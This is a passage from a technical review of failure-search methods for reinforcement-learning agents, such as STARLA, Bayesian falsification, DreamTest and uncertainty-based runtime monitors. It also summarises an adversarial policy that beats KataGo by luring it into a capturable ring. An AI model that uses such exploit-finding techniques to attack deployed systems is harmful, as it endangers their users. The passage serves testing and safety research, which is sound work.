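How far apart the tests should be depends on whether the tester wants more failures or more varied ones. Moving away from tests that have passed, as in adaptive random testing, makes sense until a test fails. After that, nearby tests are likely to fail too, so wide spacing can lower the share of tests that fail while increasing the variety of failures.

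### STARLA

STARLA (Zolfagharian et al., submitted 2022, revised 2023) is the fullest example of using agent uncertainty in a search. It reduces the computation needed to score whole episodes by reusing episodes that have already been run. A genetic algorithm cuts, joins and alters these episodes over up to ten generations, and STARLA runs most of the new episodes only at the end of the search.

The tester first runs the agent from random starts, 1,500 times in the experiments, and stores each episode as a list of states and actions.

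**Grouping states.** To join two episodes, the algorithm needs a point where they are in a similar state. It treats two states as equivalent if, for every action a, they have the same value of

⌈Q(s, a)/d⌉

where Q(s, a) is the agent's action value, d is a step size, and the brackets mean rounding up. With d = 1, this reduced about 250,000 states to 1,035 groups in one environment. Zolfagharian and colleagues describe STARLA as a data-box method, but the tester needs the agent's action values for this step, which the training data may not include.

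**Scoring.** Each episode gets three scores, and low values are better for the search:

- the total reward;
- one minus the predicted probability of failure, from a classifier that looks at which groups of states occur in the episode;
- the certainty level, i.e. the mean action margin over the episode.

Zolfagharian and colleagues use the third score to choose starting points for further changes, which differs from its use in simple ranking. They argue that a small change to the situation can easily make an unsure agent choose another action, without assuming that the agent fails where it is unsure. Uncertain episodes are therefore worth changing further even when the reward is high and the predicted probability of failure is low.

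**Crossover.** The algorithm picks a promising episode and a random step in it, then looks for another episode that contains a state from the same group. It swaps everything after the matching states, which produces two new episodes without any simulation. (The pseudocode in the article attaches the wrong part to one of them. Zolfagharian (2024), in *Safety and Reliability of DRL Agents Through Testing and Safety Monitoring*, a doctoral thesis, corrects this.)

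Zolfagharian and colleagues state that the agent takes the same action, with the same certainty, in both matching states. This would be true if the action values were identical, but not if they are equal only after rounding. With d = 1, a state with values of 41.3 for left and 41.8 for right is in the same group as a state with those values swapped, although the agent goes right in the first and left in the second. The actions can differ only when the values are close, and the certainty score favours episodes with many such states.

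**Mutation.** The algorithm picks a random step, slightly changes the state there (for example, a cart's position or speed), and runs the agent from that point. Mutation uses simulator time, so it is much rarer than crossover.

**Selection.** The best episodes on each score survive to the next generation. An archive keeps every episode that passes the threshold for at least one score. For certainty, the threshold was a mean margin of 0.04, which means the two best actions were nearly tied for most of the episode. An episode can therefore enter the archive just because the agent was unsure, without any other sign of failure.

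Finally, the tester runs the archived episodes to see which ones fail. If the agent chooses a different action from the stored one, the tester replaces the agent's current observation with the stored state. If the agent still chooses a different action, the tester discards the episode.

This replacement makes the results harder to interpret, because some failures may occur only when the agent is shown a state it is not in. Zolfagharian and colleagues defend it by arguing that real sensors are noisy and that the two states were very similar. The cosine distance between them was below 0.25 in 94% of the deviations in one environment and 99% in the other. But a distance below 0.25 still allows an angle of up to 41 degrees between the states. Cosine distance also ignores magnitude, so if the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity all doubled, the distance between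 the original and doubled states would be 0.

### What STARLA found

Zolfagharian and colleagues tested two deep Q-learning agents. In Cart-Pole, the agent moves a cart to balance a pole, and it fails if the cart leaves the track. A fallen pole does not count as a failure. In Mountain Car, an underpowered car has to build up speed to climb a hill, and the agent fails if the car crosses the left border.

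The researchers repeated the search 20 times and compared it with random testing for the same number of runs. In one scenario, the 1,500 initial episodes did not count towards the number of runs, as when another organisation has already run them. In the other, they did count, and any failures among them were included in the results.

| Environment | Initial episodes | Runs | STARLA failures | Random failures | Ratio |
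|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-Pole | Free | 5,441 | 2,367 (44%) | 1,789 (33%) | 1.32 |
| Cart-Pole | Counted | 6,941 | 2,861 (41%) | 2,291 (33%) | 1.25 |
| Mountain Car | Free | 2,948 | 466 (16%) | 390 (13%) | 1.19 |
| Mountain Car | Counted | 4,448 | 657 (15%) | 591 (13%) | 1.11 |

All four differences were statistically significant, with p-values far below 0.01, but they were small. These agents also fail so often that random testing is enough to find failures. At a failure rate of 33%, even a perfect method could find at most three times as many failures as random testing. Zolfagharian and colleagues explain that the standard reward functions they used do little to prevent these failures, and they expect real agents to fail much less often.

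It is unclear whether STARLA would work on an agent that rarely fails. Its classifier learned from 733 failed episodes in Cart-Pole and 456 in Mountain Car. At a failure rate of 1.4%, 1,500 random episodes would include about 21 failures. The tester could add failures from training, but the finished agent may no longer make those mistakes.

Even with hundreds of examples, the classifier's accuracy did not carry over fully to the search. The classifier was 97% accurate on held-out episodes in Cart-Pole and 99% in Mountain Car, but at most 45% of the episodes that the search selected for the final runs failed in Cart-Pole, and at most 17% in Mountain Car. Some had entered the archive for their low reward or low certainty, and others may have been joined at states that were not similar enough.

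Computing time also matters. A search took 89 minutes on average in Cart-Pole and 65 in Mountain Car, and Zolfagharian and colleagues acknowledge that random testing might do better where simulation is fast. Kang and colleagues ran about 627,000 random tests of a different Mountain Car agent in 12 hours. At that speed, 65 minutes would allow about 57,000 tests, and a 13% failure rate would give more than 7,000 failures, about 16 times STARLA's 466. This is only a rough estimate because the hardware was different.

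### The missing ablation

An ablation would show whether the certainty score helps by running STARLA with and without it on the same budget. Zolfagharian and colleagues instead asked whether STARLA beats random testing, whether a classifier can predict failures, and whether simple rules can describe them. The STARLA chapter in Zolfagharian's thesis addresses the same three questions. The improvement over random testing is therefore the effect of the whole method, and most of it could come from the classifier.

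Another reason for doubt is that only 128 of the 5,441 runs in Cart-Pole, and 139 of the 2,948 in Mountain Car, were mutations. Mutation is the step that should push an unsure agent into a different action. Crossover can spread the effects of a successful mutation, but the search had few chances to produce one.

Later work has not filled this gap. The thesis adds SMARLA, a monitor that uses the same grouping of states to predict safety violations while the agent is operating, but does not search for them. Kang and colleagues describe STARLA in their comparison of testing methods but do not include it in the experiments. Other methods, such as the learned failure predictor of Biagiola and Tonella, choose tests without using the agent's uncertainty. *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes running several policies on each test and keeping the solvable tests that many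 of them fail. These tests are hard for agents in general but may miss a weakness that only one agent has.

The simple ranking at the start of this section would test agent uncertainty more directly than an ablation of STARLA would, because it has no other component that could explain the result. Xu and colleagues had nearly all of the setup for this test. They ranked the same kind of candidate pool with six failure predictors and ran the top 50 candidates from each ranking, but they did not rank by the agent's own uncertainty.

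## Searching with the tester's own uncertainty

The agent's uncertainty stays fixed during testing, but the tester learns from every run. The tester can use the results so far to train a surrogate, a fast model that predicts a test's outcome without running the simulator. If the surrogate also estimates how wrong its predictions may be, the tester can weigh configurations that look dangerous against those it knows little about. A rule called the acquisition function uses the predictions and their uncertainty to choose the next test.

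### Modelling the safety margin

Bayesian optimisation looks for the minimum of an unknown function in few evaluations. *Verifying Controllers Against Adversarial Examples with Bayesian Optimization* (Ghosh, Berkenkamp and colleagues, 2018) applied it to simulated robots, some of them controlled by trained agents. The method minimises a safety margin φ(x), which is positive if the episode from configuration x meets the requirement and negative if the episode violates it. Engineers call the search for a configuration with a negative margin falsification.

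Suppose the parking agent must stay at least 0.5 m away from parked cars. The margin is then its smallest distance from them during the episode minus 0.5 m. If the smallest distance is 1.3 m, the margin is 0.8 m.

The surrogate is a Gaussian process. It treats the unknown margins as random variables and assumes that any group of them has a joint normal distribution. A kernel k(x, x′) sets the covariance between the margins at two configurations, which is higher the more similar they are. Suppose every margin has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 before testing, and the simulator is deterministic. If the first test, at x₁, has margin y₁, the formula for conditioning one normal variable on another gives a mean and variance for any other configuration:

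m(x) = k(x, x₁) y₁

s²(x) = 1 − k(x, x₁)²

If y₁ is 0.8 m and x differs only slightly from x₁, so that k(x, x₁) = 0.9, the predicted margin is 0.72 m with a standard deviation of 0.44 m. For a very different start with k(x, x₁) = 0.1, the prediction is 0.08 m with a standard deviation of 0.99 m, almost the same as before the test.

After n tests, the formulas become

m(x) = v(x)ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ y

s²(x) = k(x, x) − v(x)ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ v(x)

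Here y lists the observed margins, K contains the covariances between the tested configurations, v(x) contains those between x and each tested configuration, and σ² is the variance of any measurement noise.

Ghosh and colleagues set the prior mean to zero because they assume no knowledge of the system. This gives every untested configuration a predicted 50% chance of failure, which is far too high for an agent that fails in 1.4% of episodes. While all tests pass, the zero mean also draws the search towards untested regions, because the predicted margin is close to zero there and higher near the passes.

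### Choosing the next test

The lower-confidence-bound rule selects the configuration with the lowest value of

a(x) = m(x) − κ s(x)

The tester chooses κ. At κ = 0, the choice of configuration depends only on the predicted margin. A higher κ favours configurations whose margin could be much lower than predicted. The table applies the rule to three invented candidates, and its last column gives the probability of a negative margin under the normal distribution.

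| Candidate | Mean m (metres) | Standard deviation s (metres) | m − 0.5s | m − 2s | Chance of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: close to a failed test | −0.20 | 0.05 | **−0.225** | −0.30 | over 99.9% |
| B: between passes and failures | 0.05 | 0.15 | −0.025 | −0.25 | 37% |
| C: few tests nearby, all passed | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | **−0.40** | 16% |

With κ = 0.5 the tester runs A, which will almost certainly fail but probably in much the same way as the test next to it. With κ = 2 the tester runs C, which will probably pass but could produce a worse failure than any found so far. The choice switches at κ = 1.71.

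This rule is for finding the worst case. A tester who wants to map where failures begin could instead choose the candidate with the lowest |m(x)|/s(x). This ratio is 4 for A, 0.33 for B and 1 for C, so the tester would choose B, whose chance of failure is closest to 50%. The tester is therefore most uncertain about whether B produces a failure, yet the lower-confidence-bound rule would not select B at any value of κ.

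A tester could also explore the least-known region by choosing C, which has the highest s(x). The formula for s²(x) does not contain the observed margins, so as long as the kernel stays fixed, this rule would pick the same sequence of tests whether they all passed or all failed. It spreads tests out, much like adaptive random testing, but has no particular tendency to find failures.

The lower bound can also support a claim that there are no failures. Ghosh and colleagues prove that if the bound is positive for every configuration, then with a chosen probability, such as 95%, the agent meets the requirement in all of them. This holds only if κ is large enough, and the size needed depends on a limit on how sharply the margin can vary. A tester who treats the simulator as a black box will rarely know that limit.

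### Results on trained agents

Real specifications often combine several requirements. The overall margin is the minimum of the individual margins if every requirement must hold, and the maximum if any one is enough. These operations create kinks, whereas Gaussian processes with common kernels assume a smooth function. Ghosh and colleagues therefore fit a separate process to each requirement and combine their lower bounds with the same minimum and maximum. In a small test problem, the maximum of a sine and a cosine, the search found the minimum in about five steps in all 15 trials when it used separate processes. With a single process, it took over 35 steps and failed to find the minimum in five of the trials.

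They then tested trained agents on two tasks, Mountain Car and a robot arm that has to reach a target. They gave each method 200 runs and repeated each experiment ten times. Separate processes found the most failures on both tasks, while random testing of the arm found none in three of the ten repetitions. But on one of the two Mountain Car agents, a single process found fewer failures than random testing. Ghosh and colleagues explain that its model was so far from the true function that following it was worse than choosing at random. If the printed averages are right, the single process still found a more serious worst case than random testing (−0.39 against −0.04), so the method that finds more failures may not find the most serious one.

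These experiments show that a surrogate can help a lot if it fits the problem. Ghosh and colleagues did not run the search with κ = 0, so we can't tell how much of the improvement comes from the uncertainty term.

### Cheap and expensive simulators

Uncertainty can also help a tester decide which simulator to use. Shahrooei, Kochenderfer and Baheri (2022), in *Falsification of Learning-Based Controllers through Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization*, assume a cheap, inaccurate simulator and an expensive, accurate one. They model the relationship between the two margins as

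φ_high(x) = η φ_low(x) + gap(x)

where η is a constant and the gap has its own Gaussian process. Cheap runs then provide information about the expensive simulator, but only as far as the gap is predictable.

Their acquisition function is entropy search. For each configuration and simulator, it estimates how much a run would reduce the uncertainty about which configuration is worst. The tester divides this estimate by the resources the run would use and picks the run with the highest result. It can therefore pick a run that provides less information if that run uses fewer resources.

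Shahrooei and colleagues tested trained agents on Cart-Pole, Mountain Car and a lunar lander, with 25 to 35 runs per search. They made the low-fidelity simulator from the accurate one by adding noise to the states or rounding them to two decimal places. The table shows the lowest margin each method found on average, so more negative values mean more serious failures.

| Environment | Two simulators, noisy states | Two simulators, rounded states | Accurate simulator only | Random testing |
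|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-Pole | −0.102 | −0.102 | −0.099 | −0.098 |
| Mountain Car | −0.054 | −0.054 | −0.051 | −0.042 |
| Lunar lander | −0.362 | −0.492 | −0.551 | −0.291 |

Using both simulators reduced the number of runs on the accurate one by about 10% to 24%, depending on the task and the type of degradation. Shahrooei and colleagues assumed that an accurate run takes five times as much computation as a run on the less accurate simulator. If one less accurate run replaced each accurate run saved, total computation would fall by only 8% to 19%. On the lunar lander, the worst case found with both simulators was less serious than the one found with the accurate simulator alone.

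The average worst margin was negative even for random testing, so 25 to 35 random runs were usually enough to find a failure. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about agents that rarely fail. They also don't show how much using uncertainty helped, because no method in the comparison used the same surrogate without it.

### Predictors trained on weaker agents

A Gaussian process over margins gets little information if the oracle reports only pass or fail and every test so far has passed. Uesato and colleagues solved this problem by learning from weaker versions of the agent.

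Their predictor estimates f(x, θ), the probability that a version θ of the agent fails from configuration x. They trained it on the pass/fail outcomes from the last 150,000 training episodes of a driving agent and the last 200,000 of a humanoid. θ records how far training had progressed and how much random noise, if any, the agent used to explore. To test the finished agent, they drew a pool of random configurations (1,000 for driving and 10,000 for the humanoid) and ran the agent from the one with the highest predicted probability of failure. They repeated this with a new pool each time until the agent failed.

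To see why weaker agents help, suppose that f(x, θ) = g(x)h(θ), where g(x) is the difficulty of configuration x and h(θ) is the weakness of agent θ. A version that fails 100 times as often as the finished agent provides 100 times as many failures from which to learn g. The predictor may badly misjudge h for the finished agent, but this does not change how it ranks the configurations, because h is the same for all of them. The method does not work if the finished agent fails in ways that the weaker versions did not.

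The table gives the medians for five agents on each task. Training time is for the predictor.

| | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Random episodes to first failure | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Episodes with the predictor | 5 | 33 |
| Reduction in episodes | 198-fold | 3,100-fold |
| Predictor's training time | 5 minutes | 70 minutes |
| Reduction in total time | 27-fold | 61-fold |

Uncertainty has no explicit role in this search. Uesato and colleagues state that if the true failure probability were known, repeatedly running the configuration with the highest probability would produce a failure fastest. Uncertainty could matter only because the predictor makes mistakes. In these experiments, relying more heavily on the predictor worked better. Making the pools ten times as large reduced the median number of episodes needed to find a failure from 5 to 3 for driving and from 33 to 11 for the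 humanoid, while making them ten times smaller increased it to 23 and 173.

The humanoid predictor does contain an indirect form of uncertainty, however. It finds the 32 most similar configurations in its training data, gives each a weight wᵢ that is higher the more similar it is, and computes

f = (b + sum of wᵢ over failures) / (2b + sum of all wᵢ)

where b is a learned constant. Suppose b = 0.1 and all 32 neighbours passed. If their weights add up to 5, the prediction is 0.1/5.2, or about 2%. If the neighbours are so dissimilar that their weights add up to only 0.05, it is 0.1/0.25, or 40%. Unfamiliar configurations therefore rank as risky even if no similar one has ever failed. This could have contributed to the 3,100-fold reduction, but Uesato and colleagues report no search without the constant. The driving predictor was an ordinary neural network without this feature, so the 198-fold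 reduction did not depend on it.

### Indago and the Bayesian neural network

Indago, a tool built by Biagiola and Tonella, also ranks configurations by predicted failure alone. Its surrogate is a neural network trained on configurations and outcomes from the agent's training. Indago changes existing configurations to increase the predicted probability of failure, rather than only sampling random ones. One version uses the gradient of the prediction to find the most influential setting, such as the car's initial heading, and alters that setting first. Across the parking, humanoid and self-driving tasks combined, Indago found 50% more failures than the sampling method of Uesato and colleagues, and the agent's behaviour in these failures was 74% more diverse.

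Indago-Nexus, a 2025 extension by other researchers, uses Indago's network but searches for varied failures as well as likely ones. In the parking test by Xu and colleagues, it found 5.7 new failures in 50 runs. A later version compared five types of surrogate on the same three tasks, and the best type depended on the task.

*Surrogate Reloaded* (Montero González, 2025), a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, replaced Indago's network with a Bayesian neural network. This kind of network has a probability distribution for each weight, rather than one fixed value, and draws new values for every prediction. As with Monte Carlo dropout, the spread of repeated predictions estimates epistemic uncertainty.

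In 50 searches on the parking task, the Bayesian network led to an average of 19.14 failures out of 50 tests, 27.8% more than the standard network's 14.98. The failures were also more varied, covering 76% of the observed failure types instead of 43%.

Montero González's genetic algorithm tried to maximise only the predicted probability of failure, so the network's uncertainty does not directly explain this result. Uncertainty could still have had an indirect effect if the search used a single random prediction per candidate, because selecting the highest scores would favour candidates whose scores vary a lot. Averaging many predictions per candidate would largely remove this effect. The thesis does not compare searches with and without this effect.

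The improvement could also have other explanations. Montero González trained 144 versions of the Bayesian network, with different sizes and different ways of compensating for the rarity of failures. He tried the ten with the best validation scores in three searches each and kept the one that found the most failures, while the standard network was a fixed model from Biagiola and Tonella. The selected version did well again in the 50 new searches, so its result was not just luck. But eight of the other nine had found fewer failures than the standard network's 14.98, and the average for all ten was 12.0.

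Two of the ten versions differed only in whether they used undersampling. The sampling ratio was zero in both, so undersampling should have had no effect, and their classification scores were identical. Yet one found an average of 16.8 failures per search and the other 10.0, so averages over three searches are very noisy.

When the selected network predicted a failure, it was right 19% of the time, compared with 11% for the standard network, but it detected only 31% of all failures, compared with 48%. In a search with 50 tests, correct predictions matter more than detecting every failure. The thesis therefore supports tuning the surrogate for the search, but gives no clear evidence about whether seeking uncertain tests helps.

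### DreamTest

DreamTest, a method by Xu and colleagues, scores a configuration by simulating its episode with a world model. One part of the model turns the configuration into an initial internal state. At each step, another part imitates the agent's action, and the model updates its state using that action and the configuration. It then predicts the next observation and reward, the probability that the episode ends at this step, and the probability that the episode is a failure if it ends there.

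If dₜ is the probability of ending at step t, given that the episode has lasted that long, and yₜ is the failure prediction, DreamTest's weighted failure score is

s = Σₜ (1 − d₁)…(1 − dₜ₋₁) dₜ yₜ

Suppose an imagined episode has three steps. The probabilities of ending at each step, if the episode reaches it, are 0.1, 0.5 and 1, and the failure predictions are 0.2, 0.8 and 0.1. The overall chances of ending at each step are then 0.1, 0.45 and 0.45, so the score is 0.02 + 0.36 + 0.045 = 0.425. DreamTest generates several imagined episodes for each configuration, each with different random states and a different dropout pattern, and averages their scores.

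The imagined episodes are only roughly accurate. The model explained 82% of the variation in the agent's actions in the parking task and 64% in DonkeyCar. But the episodes only need to rank candidate tests usefully, since the tester checks every selected test in the real simulator.

Xu and colleagues compared DreamTest with five other surrogates, combining each with ranking, a genetic algorithm and, where possible, hill climbing. They allowed each combination 50 tests and repeated this ten times. They used each surrogate both as a single model and as an ensemble of ten. The table gives the average number of new failures for the best combination of each kind.

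| Method | Parking | Humanoid | DonkeyCar |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamTest, ten models | 14.5 | 21.5 | 12.2 |
| Best rival surrogate, ten models | 11.2 | 17.6 | 6.8 |
| DreamTest, one model | 10.2 | 12.7 | 7.7 |
| Best rival surrogate, one model | 5.4 | 11.7 | 6.3 |
| Best of random testing and MDPFuzz | 0.7 | 4.0 | 0.7 |

(For the best single rival on the humanoid, the article's text gives 10.8, but its table of results has 11.7.)

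With ten models, DreamTest's lead over the best competing method was statistically significant on parking (p = 0.019) and DonkeyCar (p = 0.005), but not on the humanoid (p = 0.10). On parking, MDPFuzz, a fuzzer that runs every candidate in the simulator, performed about as well as random testing. It found 0.5 new failures with its guidance towards unusual episodes and 0.7 without it, while random testing found 0.5. When Xu and colleagues grouped failures by the agent's behaviour, DreamTest with ranking also covered the most groups on parking and the humanoid, for almost any number of groups.

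The comparison covers the number of tests but not training time. Random testing has a hit rate of 1%, so it would take about 1,450 parking runs to find 14.5 new failures. Training ten world models one after another takes about 200 minutes, and the best parking search takes another 30 to 60. For a single search, DreamTest saves time only if a run takes more than about ten seconds. Using the models for several searches would lower that threshold.

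### Averaging is not seeking disagreement

Ensembles improved the best results. Going from one model to ten increased the number of new failures DreamTest found by 42% on parking, 69% on the humanoid and 58% on DonkeyCar. On parking and the humanoid, ten copies of Indago's simple network beat a single world model. But the ensembles average the models' predictions rather than choosing tests on which the models disagree.

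Suppose ten models each give configuration A a failure probability of 0.60. For configuration B, five predict 1.00 and five predict 0.10. The average is 0.60 for A and 0.55 for B, so an ensemble that ranks by average puts A first. If the tester adds the standard deviation to the average, A's score stays at 0.60, while B's rises to 0.55 + 0.45 = 1.00, so B ranks first.

Averaging probably helps because a search for the highest prediction tends to find configurations that one model overrates. The other nine models are unlikely to make the same mistake, so averaging lowers the prediction. Seeking disagreement would move these configurations back up the ranking. Some would turn out to be failures that most of the models had missed, and others would only reveal one model's error. Xu and colleagues did not test which happens more often. One of their alternative surrogates was a Gaussian process,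 which they call Kriging, but the searches used only its failure score, not its variance.

DreamTest was much worse at ranking parking layouts whose target slots did not occur in its training data. Given one failing and one passing configuration chosen at random, it gives the failing one the higher score 82% of the time on familiar slots, but only 63% on new ones. A search guided by predicted failure alone could easily overlook failures in layouts with new slots, and an uncertainty term would send more tests to them.

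More exploration might also have helped the genetic search on DonkeyCar, which mostly reproduced known failures. DreamTest was the most accurate surrogate there, but its ensemble found only 3.8 new failures with this search, compared with 6.7 for an ensemble of simpler regression models. Xu and colleagues suggest that DreamTest's accurate scores kept the search close to known failures, while noisier scores let it move further from them. Rewarding uncertainty might have had a similar effect to the noisier scores, but the same DreamTest ensemble found 12.2 new failures without an uncertainty term when it was used to rank fresh random candidates instead.

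## When uncertainty coincides with failure and when it does not

Searching by the agent's uncertainty works only if the agent tends to fail where it is unsure. Most of the evidence comes from studies of runtime monitors, programs that track a system during an episode and raise an alarm if it seems about to fail. Each episode falls into one of four cases, depending on whether the agent is unsure and whether it fails.

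Khatiri, Mohammadi Amin and colleagues (2025), in *When Uncertainty Leads to Unsafety*, counted all four combinations of certain or uncertain and safe or unsafe flights for simulated drones flying between obstacles. The drones used PX4-Avoidance, an open-source obstacle-avoidance system, rather than a policy learned by reinforcement learning. Three of the researchers labelled each flight by majority vote from a plot of its path. They called a flight uncertain if the drone moved erratically, and unsafe if it came within 1 m of an obstacle, or within 3 m on a path that looked likely to end in a collision. The flights came from two searches, one for dangerous obstacle layouts and one that also favoured layouts where repeated flights took different paths.

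| Case | Dangerous layouts (542 flights) | More varied layouts (189 flights) |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertain and unsafe | 123 (23%) | 16 (8%) |
| Uncertain but safe | 43 (8%) | 16 (8%) |
| Certain but unsafe | 15 (3%) | 9 (5%) |
| Certain and safe | 361 (67%) | 148 (78%) |

In the dangerous layouts, 74% of uncertain flights were unsafe, compared with 4% of certain ones. In the varied layouts, the figures were 50% and 6%. However, 11% of the unsafe flights in the dangerous layouts and 36% in the varied ones showed no significant uncertainty. The labels may exaggerate the connection between uncertainty and danger, because the same people judged safety and certainty from the same plot, and their definition of uncertainty lists crashing into obstacles as a possible symptom.

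### Unsure and failing

A lack of experience can cause both uncertainty and failure. Training does little to determine a network's output for unfamiliar inputs, so separately trained networks tend to disagree on those inputs, and the agent may choose a bad action. A bad action can take the agent into an even less familiar state, where the next action is likely to be worse. For example, once a car drifts towards the edge of the road, its camera shows the road from angles that were rare in training.

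In a 2024 study, Grewal and colleagues got strong results with this kind of failure. The network that steered their simulated car had learned only from sunny drives. They used recordings from earlier work that contained 265 failures, in which the car left the road either in rain, snow, fog or darkness, or in sunshine because the steering network was deliberately faulty. They set the alarm threshold using sunny drives and checked for alarms in the three seconds before each failure. Precision is the share of alarms that were correct, and recall is the share of failures that an alarm preceded.

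| Monitor | Average precision | Average recall | Recall 1 second before | Recall 3 seconds before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of 50 networks | 96% | 94% | 100% | 84% |
| Ensemble of 5 networks | 78% | 94% | 100% | 84% |
| Dropout, 32 passes | 37% | 92% | 98% | 83% |
| ThirdEye (earlier monitor) | 24% | 88% | 93% | 82% |
| SelfOracle (earlier monitor) | 60% | 79% | 94% | 64% |

Grewal and colleagues report a 6–15% increase in detected failures over the two earlier monitors. These figures are percentage points, since they match the differences in average recall between the ensembles and the earlier monitors. Most dropout alarms were false. According to the abstract, ensembles detected most failures without any false alarms, but in the most extreme weather the five-network ensemble's precision was only 42%.

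In the most extreme weather, the ensemble of 50 detected every failure three seconds ahead, but in milder rain, snow and fog it detected 70%. The faulty steering networks failed in ordinary sunshine, so the weather cannot explain the alarms there. Uncertainty within the faulty networks cannot explain them either, because Grewal and colleagues calculated uncertainty by running their own retrained networks on the recorded images. The alarms probably came from the unusual camera views as the car approached the edge of the road. If so, the high uncertainty was partly a result of the developing failure and might not have been present when the drive began.

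### Unsure but safe

An agent can be unsure because several actions are equally good. It may also handle an unfamiliar situation well because the unfamiliar feature doesn't matter or because what it learned elsewhere still applies. Hesitation can be part of a safe response. In some of the drone flights, the drone changed direction repeatedly for a few seconds and then found a safe way through.

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) presents FIPER, a monitor for robots that learned by imitating demonstrations. It is designed to avoid false alarms in these situations. FIPER uses random network distillation to score how unfamiliar the camera images are, and an entropy score calculated from many sampled actions to measure uncertainty about the next movements.

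Choosing entropy over variance matters when an agent has several good options. Suppose a robot can pass an obstacle on either side, and steering ranges from −1 to 1. If half the sampled actions are −1 and half are 1, the variance is 1. If the samples are spread evenly over the whole range, the variance is only 1/3, even though many of them would steer into the obstacle. Variance therefore ranks two clear options as more uncertain than steering at random. With the range divided into ten equal bins, the entropy is ln 2, or 0.69, for the two clear options and ln 10, or 2.30, for the even spread. Entropy ranks these two cases correctly, but it still scores two good options higher than a single one, which would have an entropy of 0.

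Römer and colleagues tested FIPER on three simulated tasks, such as stacking blocks, and on two real-robot tasks, folding a rope into a pretzel shape and pushing a chair. They made some runs unfamiliar, for example by changing the size of the blocks or the chair's initial position. FIPER raises an alarm only if both scores exceed their thresholds. The table compares this rule with one that requires only one score to exceed its threshold, using three ways to set the thresholds from successful runs.

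| Threshold | Failures detected (both scores high) | False alarms in successful runs (both scores high) | Failures detected (either score high) | False alarms in successful runs (either score high) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same at every step | 59% | 13% | 93% | 57% |
| Band around the average at each step | 72% | 16% | 98% | 82% |
| Percentile at each step | 91% | 35% | 100% | 95% |

Requiring both scores to be high removes many false alarms, so many of the high scores in successful runs must have come from only one of the two. Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures detected and the share of successes not flagged, was 0.67 for unfamiliarity alone, 0.74 for entropy alone and 0.78 for both together, compared with 0.5 for guessing. These figures may be somewhat too high, because Römer and colleagues chose each method's threshold type and averaging window based on performance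 on the same five tasks.

The false alarms also show the effect of unfamiliar conditions that do not cause failure. For the first two thresholds in the table, Römer and colleagues prove an upper limit on the false alarm rate, which they set between 1% and 10%. The proof covers successful runs under familiar conditions, but the test also included successful runs under altered ones. Even with the stricter rule, the false alarm rates in the test were 13% and 16%.

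How well unfamiliarity predicts failure varies a lot between tasks. Lee and Har tested a robot policy in 6,000 simulated runs across 12 sets of tasks with changed object positions, surroundings or object appearance. They measured AUROC, the probability that a failed run has a higher uncertainty score than a successful one, where 0.5 is no better than random guessing. For random network distillation, it ranged from 0.54 to 0.97. The method also did best in a small real-world test, where the robot had to pick up a black cup after training with a green one. Over 30 successes and 20 failures, its AUROC was 0.95, compared with 0.86 for weight perturbation. In that task, the cups that looked least familiar were apparently also the hardest to pick up.

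### Sure and failing

A search guided by uncertainty is most likely to miss failures in which the agent shows no uncertainty. A policy may memorise a movement that was right in training and repeat it when the situation has changed. In one of Lee and Har's simulated runs, the robot picked up a bowl correctly but put it down where the plate had been during training, not where the plate now was.

In that run, the weight-perturbation score exceeded its alarm threshold. The scores were much less useful in another set of tasks with moved objects, where the policy succeeded in only 21% of runs. AUROC was 0.64 for weight perturbation, 0.48 for the variance of sampled actions and 0.43 for their entropy. A value below 0.5 means that failed runs tended to have lower uncertainty than successful ones, so a tester using entropy to look for failures would have done slightly better by starting with the lowest-entropy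 runs than with the highest.

Go programs provide the clearest case of confident failure. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent to beat KataGo, a program that learned by playing against itself. The opponent lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captures it. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo with 4,096 search steps per move, a setting at which Wang and colleagues estimate KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. Yet the opponent loses to human amateurs, so it wins by exploiting a particular weakness in KataGo.

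For most of a typical lost game, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at over 99%. The estimate often collapsed only one move before the capture. A tester looking for positions where the estimate was close to 50% would have missed the positions that led to these defeats. More search helped, but even with ten million search steps per move, KataGo lost 72% of 50 games. Wang and colleagues found the weakness by training an opponent on wins and losses. This training used about 14% as much computing power as KataGo's own.

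Other Go programs share the flaw. Without further training, the opponent won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two separately trained programs. These rates are low, but one of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the strategy from game records and used it to beat both KataGo and Leela Zero when each program used 100,000 search steps per move. Networks in an ensemble can also make the same mistake if their training is similar. If five networks all estimate a 99% chance of winning in a lost position, their disagreement is zero. Wang and colleagues did not measure disagreement between the programs, so whether it was low in these positions is unknown.

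A mistaken reward can also produce confident failures. Suppose the parking agent must stay at least 0.5 m from parked cars, but its reward penalises only collisions. It may learn to pass at 0.3 m because that route is shorter. Every member of an ensemble trained with this reward would learn to prefer the same route, and more training would make them more confident in it. The agent would have practised the manoeuvre many times, so random network distillation would also give a low score. The Cart-Pole agent that Zolfagharian and colleagues tested may be a real example, since its reward did little to keep it on the track.

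An agent can also have low entropy because it is stuck. *GroundControl* (Darabi, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested vision-language models that had to find objects in simulated rooms by following written instructions. Its entropy score measures how evenly an agent used the eight available moves over a whole episode, not how unsure it was about each move. An agent that only alternates between turning left and right scores ln 2/ln 8, or 0.33, while one that reaches its goal using four moves equally often scores 0.67.

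Darabi and colleagues ranked the episodes from least to most uncertain and calculated the failure rate among the first episode, the first two, and so on. They averaged these rates, so a lower average means a better ranking. On long tasks, GPT-4o failed 83% of the time. Its average was 0.90 for entropy and 0.83 for a random ranking, so the least uncertain episodes failed more often than the rest. For GPT-5-mini, the average on long tasks was 0.65 for entropy and 0.79 for a random ranking, which does not fit the paper's conclusion that entropy is close to random on these tasks. On the shorter tasks, entropy was better than random for all three models tested.

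### When failure can no longer be avoided

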